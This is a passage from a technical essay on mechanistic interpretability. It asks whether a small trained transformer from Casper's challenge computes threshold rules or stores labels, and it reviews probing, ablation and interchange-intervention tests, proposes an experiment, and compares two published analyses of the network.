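### A rule with one stored exception

Many tasks require both a rule and some memorised cases. Cheng and Lippl designed such a task by adding one exception to transitive inference. With nine items, the learner sees that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on down to 9, but also that 6 beats 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no ranking can fit all three comparisons.

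Items 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 are still in order. A learner should infer that 1 beats 3, within one ordered section, and that 3 beats 7, across the loop. Cheng and Lippl cite a real case, Texas Hold'em poker, where the chances of winning with different starting hands contain loops of this kind. In the hands they sampled, inferences within and across sections were usually correct.

Cheng and Lippl solved the task exactly for kernel models. Let r(j) be the rank that the model learns for item j. The theorem gives two formulas for the score of j against k, where a positive score means that j wins:

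- for an unseen pair, r(j) − r(k)
- for a training pair, m × (correct answer) + (1 − m) × (r(j) − r(k)), where the correct answer is 1 or −1

The stored term is m × (correct answer), where m = α/(α + 1/c). Here α is the conjunctivity factor, and c is larger when training penalises large weights less.

With α = 0.15, roughly the value for a ReLU network, and c = 10, m is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The score of 6 against 4 is then 0.6 + 0.4 × (r(6) − r(4)), so the model learns the exception only if the rank difference is above −1.5. The same limit applies to every other training pair, taken with the winner first. These are the ranks that Cheng and Lippl's formula gives:

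| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.35 | −0.85 |

The ranks fall from item 1 to item 4, rise from item 4 to item 6, then fall again. The exception fits these ranks because item 6 ranks above item 4. The pairs 4 over 5 and 5 over 6 don't fit, and the model gets them right only because of the stored term.

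The reversal comes from the penalty on weights. Ranks stay small if each ordered section is centred near zero, so they have to rise somewhere between the two sections, but the stored terms stay small only if the ranks inside the loop are flat. Training balances the two. A larger α reduces the penalty on stored terms and increases the penalty on ranks, so it favours a steeper rise relative to the other ranks.

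A stronger penalty leads to systematic errors. This table compares the scores at c = 10 with those at c = 0.5, where m is only about 0.07. All four scores should be positive.

| Comparison | Kind of pair | c = 10 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 over 4 | Training (the exception) | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 4 over 5 | Training | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| 1 over 3 | Unseen, within a section | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 3 over 7 | Unseen, across the loop | 0.11 | −0.03 |

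Inferences within a section are correct for any α below 1, but those across the loop are fragile. With nine items and α = 0.15, the model ranks 7 above 3 once c falls below about 3.6, and it starts to get 4 over 5 and 5 over 6 wrong when c is about 1. Even with no penalty beyond the preference for small weights, it ranks 7 above 3 if α is above 1/3. Adding items to the ordered sections makes inference across the loop harder, because each section's own centre matters more. A model with α = 0 has flat ranks in the loop and makes the right inferences, but it can't learn the exception.

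Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands was likely to win. When the order had no exception, the models inferred it. When it had one, they still inferred the order within sections, but their answers were inconsistent on the loop and across it, and some models did worse than chance. Adding items to the ordered sections reduced performance more than lengthening the loop did.

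They also trained only the last layer of each model, with penalties of different strengths. As the penalty grew, accuracy on 4 against 5 and 5 against 6 fell much faster than on the exception, and the models' answers on 3 against 7 became systematically wrong. Training only the last layer is almost the same as fitting a kernel model, so the theory's agreement with these results is less surprising than its agreement with the results from fine-tuning all the weights. The theory did not explain the results of a third method, LoRA, which trains small added matrices. With LoRA, a less restrictive setting often gave worse results.

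The theory describes a network that is partly a rule and partly a store of cases. Its stored terms make it more accurate on training pairs than on unseen ones, as Casper's network is. But cutoffs fitted separately to each row would also produce that gap, because they would be right for every training pair and sometimes wrong for the unseen pairs in between. Casper's labels also have no isolated exceptions like 6 over 4, since the periodic term affects whole rows.

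### Many partial rules

Large language models may do arithmetic with many narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on questions such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later MLP layers were enough to produce nearly all the correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to recognisable patterns, such as an even first number. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. The model picks the correct answer because many such neurons raise that answer's score.

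Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these, which they call heuristics. To check that the model uses them, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on questions that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other questions fell by less. Switching off the neurons that matched a particular question lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

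They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. By the definitions above, each heuristic is a small rule, since it applies to many questions, including ones outside the training data. A response to results from 150 to 180 combines a rising threshold with a falling one, while a response to even numbers is periodic. The collection therefore resembles the mixture of edges and bars in Casper's grid. It also has a similar weakness. The questions that Llama3-8B got wrong matched no fewer heuristics than the others, but the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

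The model uses many rules, but far fewer than the number of entries in a lookup table. Each operation has 3,200 important neurons, while a table for addition would need about 500,000 entries to cover every pair of whole numbers with a sum of 1,000 or less. The heuristics developed gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues tested versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training and found that the heuristics already explained most of the correct answers in the earliest version they tested. They found no sign of an older method that the model later dropped.

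The researchers chose the types of heuristic by eye, so a more unified method could look like separate patterns. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in GPT-J, one of the same four models, suggests that this is partly what happened. Neurons that read different parts of one helix would respond to ranges, even numbers and last digits, just as the heuristics do. The thousands of seemingly separate rules may therefore depend on a single learned code for which numbers are close in size and in remainder.

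## Tests that can tell the accounts apart

Some tests that can distinguish a threshold rule from a store of labels use only the network's outputs. Others measure its activations, or change them and measure the effect on its outputs.

### Counting reversals

The test that takes the least compute holds one input fixed, varies the other, and counts how often the answer changes. For Casper's network, 12,769 runs cover the whole grid. In row 40, a threshold rule changes its answer once, and so does a network that copies the nearest training pair in the row. A lookup table that guesses on unseen pairs would change its answer about 42 times, because three-quarters of the 112 steps along the row involve at least one guess, and half of those change the answer. A low count therefore rules out a pure lookup table, but it doesn't distinguish a rule from interpolation.

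The network's output scores are more informative than its answers. In row 30, every label from y = 50 to y = 112 is 1, and about half of these pairs were in the training set. If the network adds a score for x to a score for y, the trained pairs should score no higher on average than the unseen ones between them. A conjunctive response would raise the trained pairs' scores above those of the unseen pairs. To confirm that training caused this gap, we could swap the two halves and retrain the network, which should reverse the gap. Separately fitted cutoffs wouldn't produce it, because all these pairs are far from the cutoff at 20.5.

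Larger networks have too many inputs to test them all, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose we'd have to change at least 10% of the labels in a long row so that they never fall from 1 to 0. Somewhere in the row is a point with as many 1s to its left as 0s to its right, and those 1s and those 0s each make up at least 5% of the row. If a sample includes one of those 1s and one of those 0s, the labels must fall somewhere between them. A sample of 100 random positions misses at least one of the two groups with a probability of at most 2 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1.2%, however long the row is.

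Reversals can be harder to detect in numerical scores than in labels. If a million scores rise from each block of ten to the next but fall within every block, only about 1 in 111,000 random pairs will show a fall. Comparing neighbours finds this pattern at once, but would probably miss a single large drop halfway through a list that otherwise rises. A good test therefore compares scores at many distances. Doubling the distance from 1 up to a million takes about 20 steps, so the work grows slowly with the length of the list.

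Running Casper's network at y = 10 and y = 60 in rows 30 and 98 should be enough to show that its output isn't unate in y. In a network with dozens of inputs, the direction of one input's effect might reverse only for rare combinations of the other inputs, so sampling can show that reversals are uncommon but can't rule them out.

### Proving that no reversal exists

For some ReLU networks, integer programming can provide that proof. An integer program looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, where some of the numbers must be whole. Each ReLU neuron needs one variable d that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between −M and M, its output h = max(0, z) is the only number that satisfies all of these:

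- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ M × d
- h ≤ z + M × (1 − d)

When d is 1, these force h to equal z, and when d is 0 they force h to be 0.

To check that a score never falls as y increases, we give a mixed-integer linear solver two copies of the network with the same inputs, except that the second copy has a larger y. The solver finds the greatest amount by which the first score can exceed the second. If that amount is zero or less, the score never falls. The encoding uses one binary variable per neuron, so two copies of an MLP with 1,024 neurons need 2,048, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with that number. Attention is harder to encode because softmax isn't piecewise linear.

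Casper's network doesn't need a solver, since running it on every pair gives an exact answer. Even a complete proof describes only the network's outputs, so a network that had stored every label of a monotone rule would pass.

### Reading the activations

Inside the network, we might find a number that behaves like a cutoff. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

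A linear probe tests only whether the information is there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of information that a network doesn't use. Take a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add a neuron that outputs −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it's feminine. If the neuron has no outgoing weights, a probe can recover the subject's gender from it perfectly, but the neuron never affects the model's output. Similarly, a neuron could output 64.5 for row 40 without influencing the label.

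The probe may also have learned the answers itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) credits Hewitt and Liang with one remedy, which is to control for the probe's capacity to memorise. For Casper's network, we could replace each x's cutoff with a random number and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Only the difference in accuracy between the two probes would count as evidence.

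We should also test the probe on rows it wasn't trained on, where it can succeed only if the network encodes different rows' cutoffs in the same way. This test works even when the cutoffs vary erratically from one x to the next. However, an interpolating network might also pass, since rows with similar cutoffs have similar labels and so tend to get similar vectors.

The network's mistakes allow a more demanding test. Suppose the network wrongly outputs 1 at (40, 63) and (40, 64). If it compares y with a cutoff, its cutoff for row 40 must be about 62.5 instead of 64.5, and a probe trained on other rows should output about 62.5 for row 40. If the probe outputs 64.5, either it isn't measuring the cutoff that the network uses or the mistakes have another source.

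### Removing a part

An ablation tests whether the network needs some part of its activations. Zero ablation sets that part to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. The choice between them can reverse the result. Suppose a network scores each pair as y − c(x), and we ablate y. In row 30, where c(x) is 20.5, mean ablation replaces every y with 56, so the score is always 35.5 and the network gets 92 of the 113 pairs right. Zero ablation makes the score −20.5 everywhere, and the network gets only 21 right.

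Neither number is evidence for a threshold rule, because a lookup table also fails without y. Ablating a part can show that the network needs it, but not how the network uses it.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, mainly replace activations with those from another input, so that each component takes only values it could really have. They measure how much of the network's behaviour a selected set of components can produce:

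faithfulness = (m(selected) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m is the difference between the scores of two answers. If m is 10 for the full network, 2 when every component is ablated, and 8 when only the selected components are intact, the faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness for selections of many sizes. For Casper's network, plotting faithfulness against the number of neurons left intact would show whether a handful is enough to produce the answers or hundreds are needed.

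Networks can also compensate for ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites studies in which backup attention heads or later layers took over from ablated components, and warns that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role.

### Swapping a part

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be equivalent under an account, and checks whether the output stays the same. If only y − c(x) matters, then (30, 50) and (40, 94) are equivalent, since both score 29.5. But the test is easy to pass if we make the swap too late, because just before the output, any two pairs with the same answer are interchangeable, even in a lookup table.

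An interchange intervention sets part of the network to the value it would have on a different input. We use the proposed rule to predict the new answer, then check it. Here is one for the rule "y above the cutoff for x":

| | x | y | Cutoff | y − cutoff | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 50 | 20.5 | 29.5 | 1 |
| Source | 40 | 90 | 64.5 | 25.5 | 1 |
| Base with the source's cutoff | 30 | 50 | 64.5 | −14.5 | 0 |

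We run the network on the source, (40, 90), and record the activations that supposedly hold the cutoff. We then run it on the base, (30, 50), with those activations inserted. Under the rule, the output should change to 0. The network outputs 1 for both original pairs, so a 0 couldn't come from keeping the base's output or copying the source's.

The swap has to be partial, because replacing everything the network has computed from x is the same as running it on (40, 50), and any accurate network will answer 0. The test is informative only if we change the neurons or the direction said to hold the cutoff and leave everything else the network computed from 30 unchanged.

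If we choose two different rows from 26 to 31 at random, along with a random y, their labels differ only about 5% of the time. An intervention that did nothing would therefore match the rule's predictions in about 95% of cases. We can score only the cases in which the answer should change, so that an intervention that does nothing scores zero.

A rule with several steps needs a test of each step and of the steps together. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, describe such tests for a two-layer transformer trained to classify whether a logical formula can be true. They compare each step of their explanation with the matching part of the network, and also replace that part with the step to check whether the output stays the same. They then repeat both tests on all the steps up to that point combined, because small errors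 can accumulate. For example, if finding the cutoff, subtracting it from y and checking the sign each fail on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on 6%.

Casper's grid allows about 163 million combinations of base and source, so we'd have to sample them. With 10,000 swaps and a failure rate of 2%, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points.

### Too many explanations

Several explanations of a network may all get a perfect score on the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.

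They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment with other networks, the median number of matches grew from 8 with two neurons per layer to 3,700 with five.

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit a network trained on it. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Casper's grid of 12,769 pairs should rule out many more explanations. But richer data may not be enough, since a larger network that learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its small final layers.

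Many of these explanations may be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds multiple valid circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that structurally different circuits implement identical functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* finds that alternative circuits are more common when a model is unsure of its answer. Casper's network is probably unsure about pairs next to a cutoff, where we'd most like to know how it decides.

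Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique, or only has to let us predict and control the network. The difference between a shared rule and stored cases matters here because the two can give different answers on pairs far from the training data. It doesn't matter which neurons subtract the cutoff from y, or whether several groups do so in parallel.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

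A network may spread one quantity over many neurons, so researchers often transform its activations before swapping any of them. This transformation, called an alignment map, is meant to give each quantity its own set of coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the map by adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effects. Standard DAS allows only rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. They assumed that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

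Casper's grid shows why this is possible. If all 12,769 pairs have different activations, a flexible enough map can assign each pair its own coordinates, labelled "cutoff" and "y". When we swap the cutoffs of two pairs, the map can turn the new combination into any activation that produces the answer we predicted. The map would pass every test, but the lookup table would be in the map, not the network.

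In practice, too, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks for a task about whether two pairs of objects match. They reached 100% on untrained language models for a task about which of two people receives something. The accuracy of linear maps followed the models' progress in training more closely. A flexible map failed when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested it on names that weren't used to fit it.

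Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, but argue that it doesn't make every explanation equally good. They say any such map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since it lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and they think a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help with that. We can test this on Casper's network by fitting the map on some rows and checking whether it works on others. I expect a map that had only memorised pairs to fail on the other rows.

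### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully prevent misleading results. *Parasite Features* describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. Swapping values along the combined direction makes the output follow the property, even if the network never connects the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used this to make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether a language model chose a singular or plural verb.

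The researchers found a more plausible false explanation in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The explanation was that the model has a variable for carrying a one, as in 27 + 64. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a plane in the activations where swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing this plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The researchers note that other parts of the model could have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly uses the plane to add.

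Additive scores are especially easy to imitate in this way. If a network computes y − c(x), inserting a cutoff that is 44 higher should lower the score by 44 for every y. But an intervention based on a false explanation could produce the same shift by linking any direction that separates the rows to one that lowers the output score. Testing more values of y wouldn't reveal the error. We'd also have to remove the supposed cutoff direction and check that the network can no longer place each row's boundary correctly.

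*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A successful swap is therefore better evidence if we specified the neurons or the direction in advance.

### Networks with a known mechanism

We can check these tests on networks whose mechanism we know. Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built ReLU network that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For the first pair, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both output 0 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so we know that these two neurons compare the first pair and can check whether a method finds them.

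Hand-built networks would be just as useful for the question about thresholds. We could build one that computes y − c(x) and another that stores individual pairs. If each number has its own on-off input, the second network could store the pair (30, 50) with the neuron max(0, [x = 30] + [y = 50] − 1), which outputs 1 only for that pair. A test that gives the same result for both networks can't help us decide which kind Casper trained.

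Trained networks are usually less tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study that found no direct match between sets of neurons in a trained network and the steps of the equality task, but rotating the activations revealed one. Mueller and colleagues used an intermediate option, a model trained to contain a known circuit, to measure how reliably each method ranked the circuit's real connections above the others.

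### An experiment with planted cutoffs

The following experiment would apply these tests to a network with a known task but an unknown mechanism. Planting a single rule, such as "answer 1 if y is above c(x)", and leaving out every pair that could reveal the cutoff for row 90 would not be a fair test if x and y have separate embeddings. The network could not learn that 90 lies between 89 and 91. Its training data would not determine the missing cutoff, so even a network that had learned a general rule could get that cutoff right only by chance.

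A second rule can supply the missing information. The network would be a one-layer transformer like Casper's, but with separate embeddings for x and y and a third token that selects rule A or rule B. Under rule A, the label in row x changes from 0 to 1 at y = 29 + x/2, rounded down, so the first 1 is at y = 29 in row 0 and at y = 85 in row 112. Under rule B, the change comes 20 columns later in every row. We would train on a random 80% of the pairs under each rule, but leave out all rule A pairs in rows 73 to 112, so the network would see those values of x only under rule B.

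If the network uses one score, y − c(x), with a different threshold for each rule, it can learn c(x) from rule B and apply it to rule A. These are the numbers of mistakes that different accounts predict on the 4,520 withheld pairs:

| What the network does in the withheld rows | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Guesses, like a lookup table | about 2,260 |
| Has separate cutoffs for each rule, so relies on y alone | about 1,120 |
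| Copies the row with the most similar rule B labels | about 400 |
| Uses a shared score | about 10 |

For the control, we shuffle the cutoffs of rule B among the rows and leave rule A unchanged. Each row still has one cutoff under each rule, but neither helps the network predict the other. If a shared score caused the success in the main experiment, mistakes should rise to about 1,100. Shuffling both sets of cutoffs in the same way would only rename the values of x, so it wouldn't be a useful control. A third set of networks, trained on coin-toss labels, would show what the measurements look like when a network has to memorise.

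We'd then take these measurements:

1. **Reversals.** Run all 25,538 inputs and count how often the answer changes along each row.
2. **The pattern of mistakes.** A network that copies the most similar row should make no mistakes in row 73 and about 20 in row 112. One that uses a shared score should make about equally few in every row.
3. **Trained and unseen pairs.** Compare their output scores far from the cutoffs, where only a conjunctive response should produce a gap.
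4. **Swaps between rules.** Find the direction that carries the cutoff using rule B and half the rows, then use it to change answers under rule A in the other rows.
5. **Removal.** Erase that direction and check whether the network can still place the boundaries under either rule.

For the swap, the base could be (20, 50) under rule A and the source (80, 100) under rule B. The network should output 1 for both. Swapping in the cutoff from row 80 would put the first 1 under rule A at y = 69, so the output for the base should change to 0. That change would be strong evidence for a shared score, since the network was never trained on row 80 under rule A. In the shuffled control, the same swap should do no better than chance.

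We should repeat every condition with several random seeds, changing both the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. With five seeds per condition, all five networks in the main experiment would beat all five controls by chance only 1 time in 252. We could also try small and large initial weights, since their size affects whether training reshapes a network's features. The architecture somewhat favors a shared score, because with attention frozen, x makes the same contribution to each neuron's input under both rules. A success would therefore show that this network learned to use a shared score, but not that other architectures would.

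If the network fails on rows 73 to 112, we could leave out rows 37 to 76 instead. Their cutoffs lie between those of rows that the network was trained on under rule A, so it could estimate them by interpolating between the rows on either side. If it succeeded on rows 37 to 76 but not on rows 73 to 112, that would suggest it had learned which rows are alike, but not a score that extends beyond the cutoffs in its training data.

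## Two accounts of the same small transformer

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published their account of Casper's network on 25 May 2023 in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, after about 24 hours of work and a few days of further tests. Later that year, Goldstein replied in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* that the network contains a coherent algorithm that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had missed. Both analyses fix the attention weights at their averages and examine what x and y each contribute.

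### Freezing the attention

When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn froze all eight attention heads in this way, the network gave the same answer as the original for 92.9% of pairs and a different answer for about 900. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 92.7%. They concluded that attention does little in this network, and that its variation is probably noise that the later layers have learned to correct for. They expected a network trained with fixed attention to do almost as well, but they didn't train one.

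Goldstein repeated the test but left some heads unfrozen.

| Heads left unfrozen | Agreement with the full network |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Any one of the six heads other than 2 and 4 | 92.9% to 93.3% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Two heads therefore account for about 6 of the 7.1 lost percentage points. Head 2 is the only one whose position scores favour y over x. In both heads, attention tends to increase with the size of the number, while the other heads have more jagged patterns. Goldstein's working hypothesis is that heads 2 and 4, and mostly head 2, carry a noisy value of y to the third position. These results make it less likely that the variation is just noise, but the later layers could also have adapted to whichever heads happened to vary most. Training a network with fixed attention would help settle this.

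The evidence for the first premise, that x and y get separate scores, is therefore mixed. The frozen network has additive scores before the MLP by construction, and it keeps about 93% of the answers. The other 7% depend on attention weights that vary from pair to pair, which creates interactions between x and y. Neither account measures the size of these interactions, but we could do so by applying the interaction test to the neurons' inputs with attention unfrozen.

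Goldstein also trained linear classifiers to identify x and y from the residual stream after attention. The classifiers identified x correctly 100% of the time and y 78% of the time. He inferred that the network passes on x completely but y only partly, and so fails to learn the exact cutoffs.

But the network doesn't need to distinguish every value of y to get the labels right. Across all rows of the labelling program, the label changes at only 56 different places along y, which divide the 113 values into 57 groups of neighbours. Within each row, for example, the label is the same for all 19 values from 94 to 112. If the network distinguished only these groups, a classifier could identify y only about half the time, so an accuracy of 78% is more than the task needs. We'd still have to know which errors the classifier makes, because confusing 64 with 65 could put a pair on the wrong side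 of a cutoff, while confusing 100 with 101 does no harm.

The perfect score for x is also more than the task needs, since there are only 64 different rows of labels. The score may be perfect mostly because every token has its own embedding.

### Two filters joined by AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran a principal component analysis on the network's activations after attention and before the MLP. In the first two components, the pairs with answers 0 and 1 were already almost separate. They found two directions, α and β, and a threshold on each. Predicting 1 when a pair is above both thresholds reproduces 97.4% of the full network's answers and 97.9% of the frozen network's. On this account, the MLP computes the AND of the two threshold tests, so that the readout can separate the classes with a single flat boundary.

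In the frozen network, each direction gives an additive score, a₁(x) + b₁(y) for α and a₂(x) + b₂(y) for β. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call these scores filters. The two filters consist of four lists of 114 numbers, with one number for each token in the network's vocabulary, or 456 numbers in all. Together with two thresholds, the filters reproduce 91.5% of the full network's answers. This is what Heimersheim and Hobbhahn mean by memorising in compressed form, since the grid has 12,769 labels, 28 times the 456 numbers in the filters.

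The ratio of 28 is misleading, though, because each label takes only one bit, while the 456 numbers, at 32 bits each, take 14,592 bits, more than all the labels. The lists compress the labels only if rough values are good enough. They may well be, because specifying one of 114 possible cutoffs takes only about 7 bits, and at 7 bits per number the lists would need about 3,200 bits.

A 91.5% match isn't hard to reach either, because a single rising rule with one cutoff per row can get 93.7% of the labels right with only 113 numbers. The filters' 97.9% match with the frozen network is stronger evidence, because the filters come from that network's own weights.

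They then tested the AND rule with causal scrubbing, swapping in values from other inputs wherever the rule implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

| What they swapped | Full network | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the two main directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Everything except the three main directions | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Everything except the two main directions, plus values on the same side of each threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
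| The same, plus one filter's value wherever the other filter is below its threshold | 94.1% | 88.8% |

The post describes the measure behind these percentages in two ways. It first defines performance as the share of answers that match those of the untouched full network. It then presents the results as accuracy against the true labels, with the full network's 98.6% as the maximum. The table's 99.3% exceeds that maximum. For accuracy to reach 99.3%, random swaps would have to reduce the network's roughly 180 mistakes by about 90.

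The figures are more likely to be agreement with the full network, because the maximum that the post gives for the frozen network, 92.9%, is its agreement with the full network, while its accuracy is 92.7%. If so, the maximum for the full network is 100%, and making all the swaps lowers agreement by 5.9 percentage points instead of the 4 or so that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report.

On either reading, most answers stay the same after the swaps, which is good evidence that the MLP mainly uses which side of each threshold a pair is on. But as the two researchers acknowledge, the swaps happen after attention, so they don't test how the scores depend on x and y. A score that rises steadily with y and one that jumps around could both produce this result.

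### Four neurons out of 1,024

Goldstein looked at individual MLP neurons instead. He multiplied each neuron's output by its effect on the difference between the network's two answers, which shows how strongly the neuron supports 1 or 0 for each pair. He then sorted the neurons with the strongest effects into five families. One supports 1 towards the right of a row, another supports 1 across a whole row, a third supports 0 towards the left, and a fourth supports 0 towards the right. The fifth family is small and supports 1 towards the left, often where he would have expected the opposite.

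With the rest of the MLP and the residual stream set to zero, one neuron from each of the four main families matched the full network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. Goldstein chose these neurons by hand from about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ possible sets of four. Having that many sets to choose from doesn't explain the match, because the best of that many coin-toss labellings would match only about 53% of pairs. We don't know how well a typical set would do, but we could find out by repeatedly drawing one neuron at random from each family. We also don't know whether the network needs these four neurons, though it probably doesn't, because each family contains many similar ones.

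The four neurons' 98.7% agreement with the full network should also be compared with a better baseline. The network is right on 98.6% of pairs, so Casper's labelling program matches its answers 98.6% of the time without containing any information about its weights. The four neurons do barely better, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's AND rule does worse, at 97.4%. The two researchers didn't expect the labelling program to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour, but by this measure it does. However, the program can't predict any of the network's roughly 180 mistakes, so counting how many of those mistakes each account reproduces would be a more informative test.

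Goldstein noticed that some of his neurons overshoot the true edges and that others compensate. A row's cutoff is then the point where the scores for 0 and 1 are equal, which may be far from where any neuron switches on. For example, if one neuron adds max(0, y − 9) to the score for 1 and another adds max(0, 40 − y) to the score for 0, the output changes from 0 to 1 between y = 24 and y = 25, although the neurons switch at 9 and 40.

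The four neurons do poorly on rows whose label changes twice. Goldstein calls most of these rows a mess, although rows 36 and 50 look reasonable. There are only 20 such rows, so the overall match can be high even if many of their cutoffs are wrong.

The third premise, that the network combines thresholds, has the most support. Two directions or four neurons can reproduce nearly all the answers, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also intervened on their two directions. A frozen network is a vote of 1,024 threshold rules even before training, so the finding is that so few directions or neurons are enough.

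### Rising and falling curves

Goldstein's extended embeddings give every neuron one number for each value of x and one for each value of y. He plotted these numbers for the same four neurons.

| Neuron | Votes for | Curve for y | Curve for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 877 | 0, towards the right | Roughly rising | Roughly rising on selected rows |
| 397 | 0, towards the left | Roughly falling | Unclear |
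| 632 | 1, towards the right | Roughly rising | Roughly falling on selected rows |
| 78 | 1, across the row | Small and erratic | Positive for all-1 rows, negative for all-0 rows |

The curves for y are more convincing because they include all 113 values. But Goldstein judged them by eye, and they were less smooth than he had hoped. A rank correlation with a permutation baseline would show how strong the trends are.

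These curves use averaged attention, which leaves out the variation in heads 2 and 4, so the real scores may be smoother. In Goldstein's plot of the answers, stray lines broke up most rows when every head was frozen, and unfreezing these two heads made the rows smoother. We could include the effect of attention by averaging each neuron's input in the full network over x for each y.

The curves for x are erratic across all the rows. Goldstein found trends by selecting rows according to how their true labels change. For neuron 877, he selected the 11 rows, between rows 72 and 108, whose labels change from 1 to 0 at the diagonal edge. Their cutoffs fall from 60.5 to 24.5. If the neuron's score rises with y, and the neuron has to switch on earlier in later rows, then its score for x has to rise as well. A network that had stored 11 unrelated cutoffs would show the same trend, so this is weak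 evidence for a rule that connects the rows.

Goldstein also checked whether the two curves were consistent with each other. For each selected row, he added neuron 877's number for x to its number for y = 133 − x, the value of y on the diagonal edge. If the neuron's threshold follows the diagonal, the total should be constant. The total was flatter than the curve for x alone, but it looked flatter still when he used y = 134 − x, and he wondered whether he was overfitting.

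This test can't determine which diagonal the neuron follows. Suppose the neuron's number for x is 0.1x and its number for y is 0.1y. The total is then 13.3 everywhere along x + y = 133 and 10 everywhere along x + y = 100. A constant total shows that the two curves have matching slopes. The position of the edge depends on the neuron's constant and on the other neurons.

Goldstein did the same for neuron 632 along the steep curve y = x⁴/40,000, and the total was again flatter. This test is harder because the curve for x has to bend in the right way, but he describes the fit as very rough.

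He suspected, but did not test, that with more training and more data the curves would become fully monotone and fit together like puzzle pieces. Even if he were right about the general trend, the labels don't require the network to put y = 94 to 112 in order, so a perfectly accurate network could still have a jagged curve there.

For the second premise, there is some evidence of a broad trend in y, but not of a correct order between consecutive numbers. For x, the trends on selected rows add little to what the labels already imply.

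### A transformer built by hand

Before he wrote his reply, Goldstein checked whether his idea could work by setting the weights of a small transformer by hand at a hackathon in July 2023. Each value of y is represented by one number, y itself, and each value of x by 26 numbers, most of them for possible cutoffs. One attention head copies the numbers for x to the third position, and another copies the number for y. Of the 26 MLP neurons, 24 compare y with a cutoff, and the other two handle rows that are all 1 or all 0.

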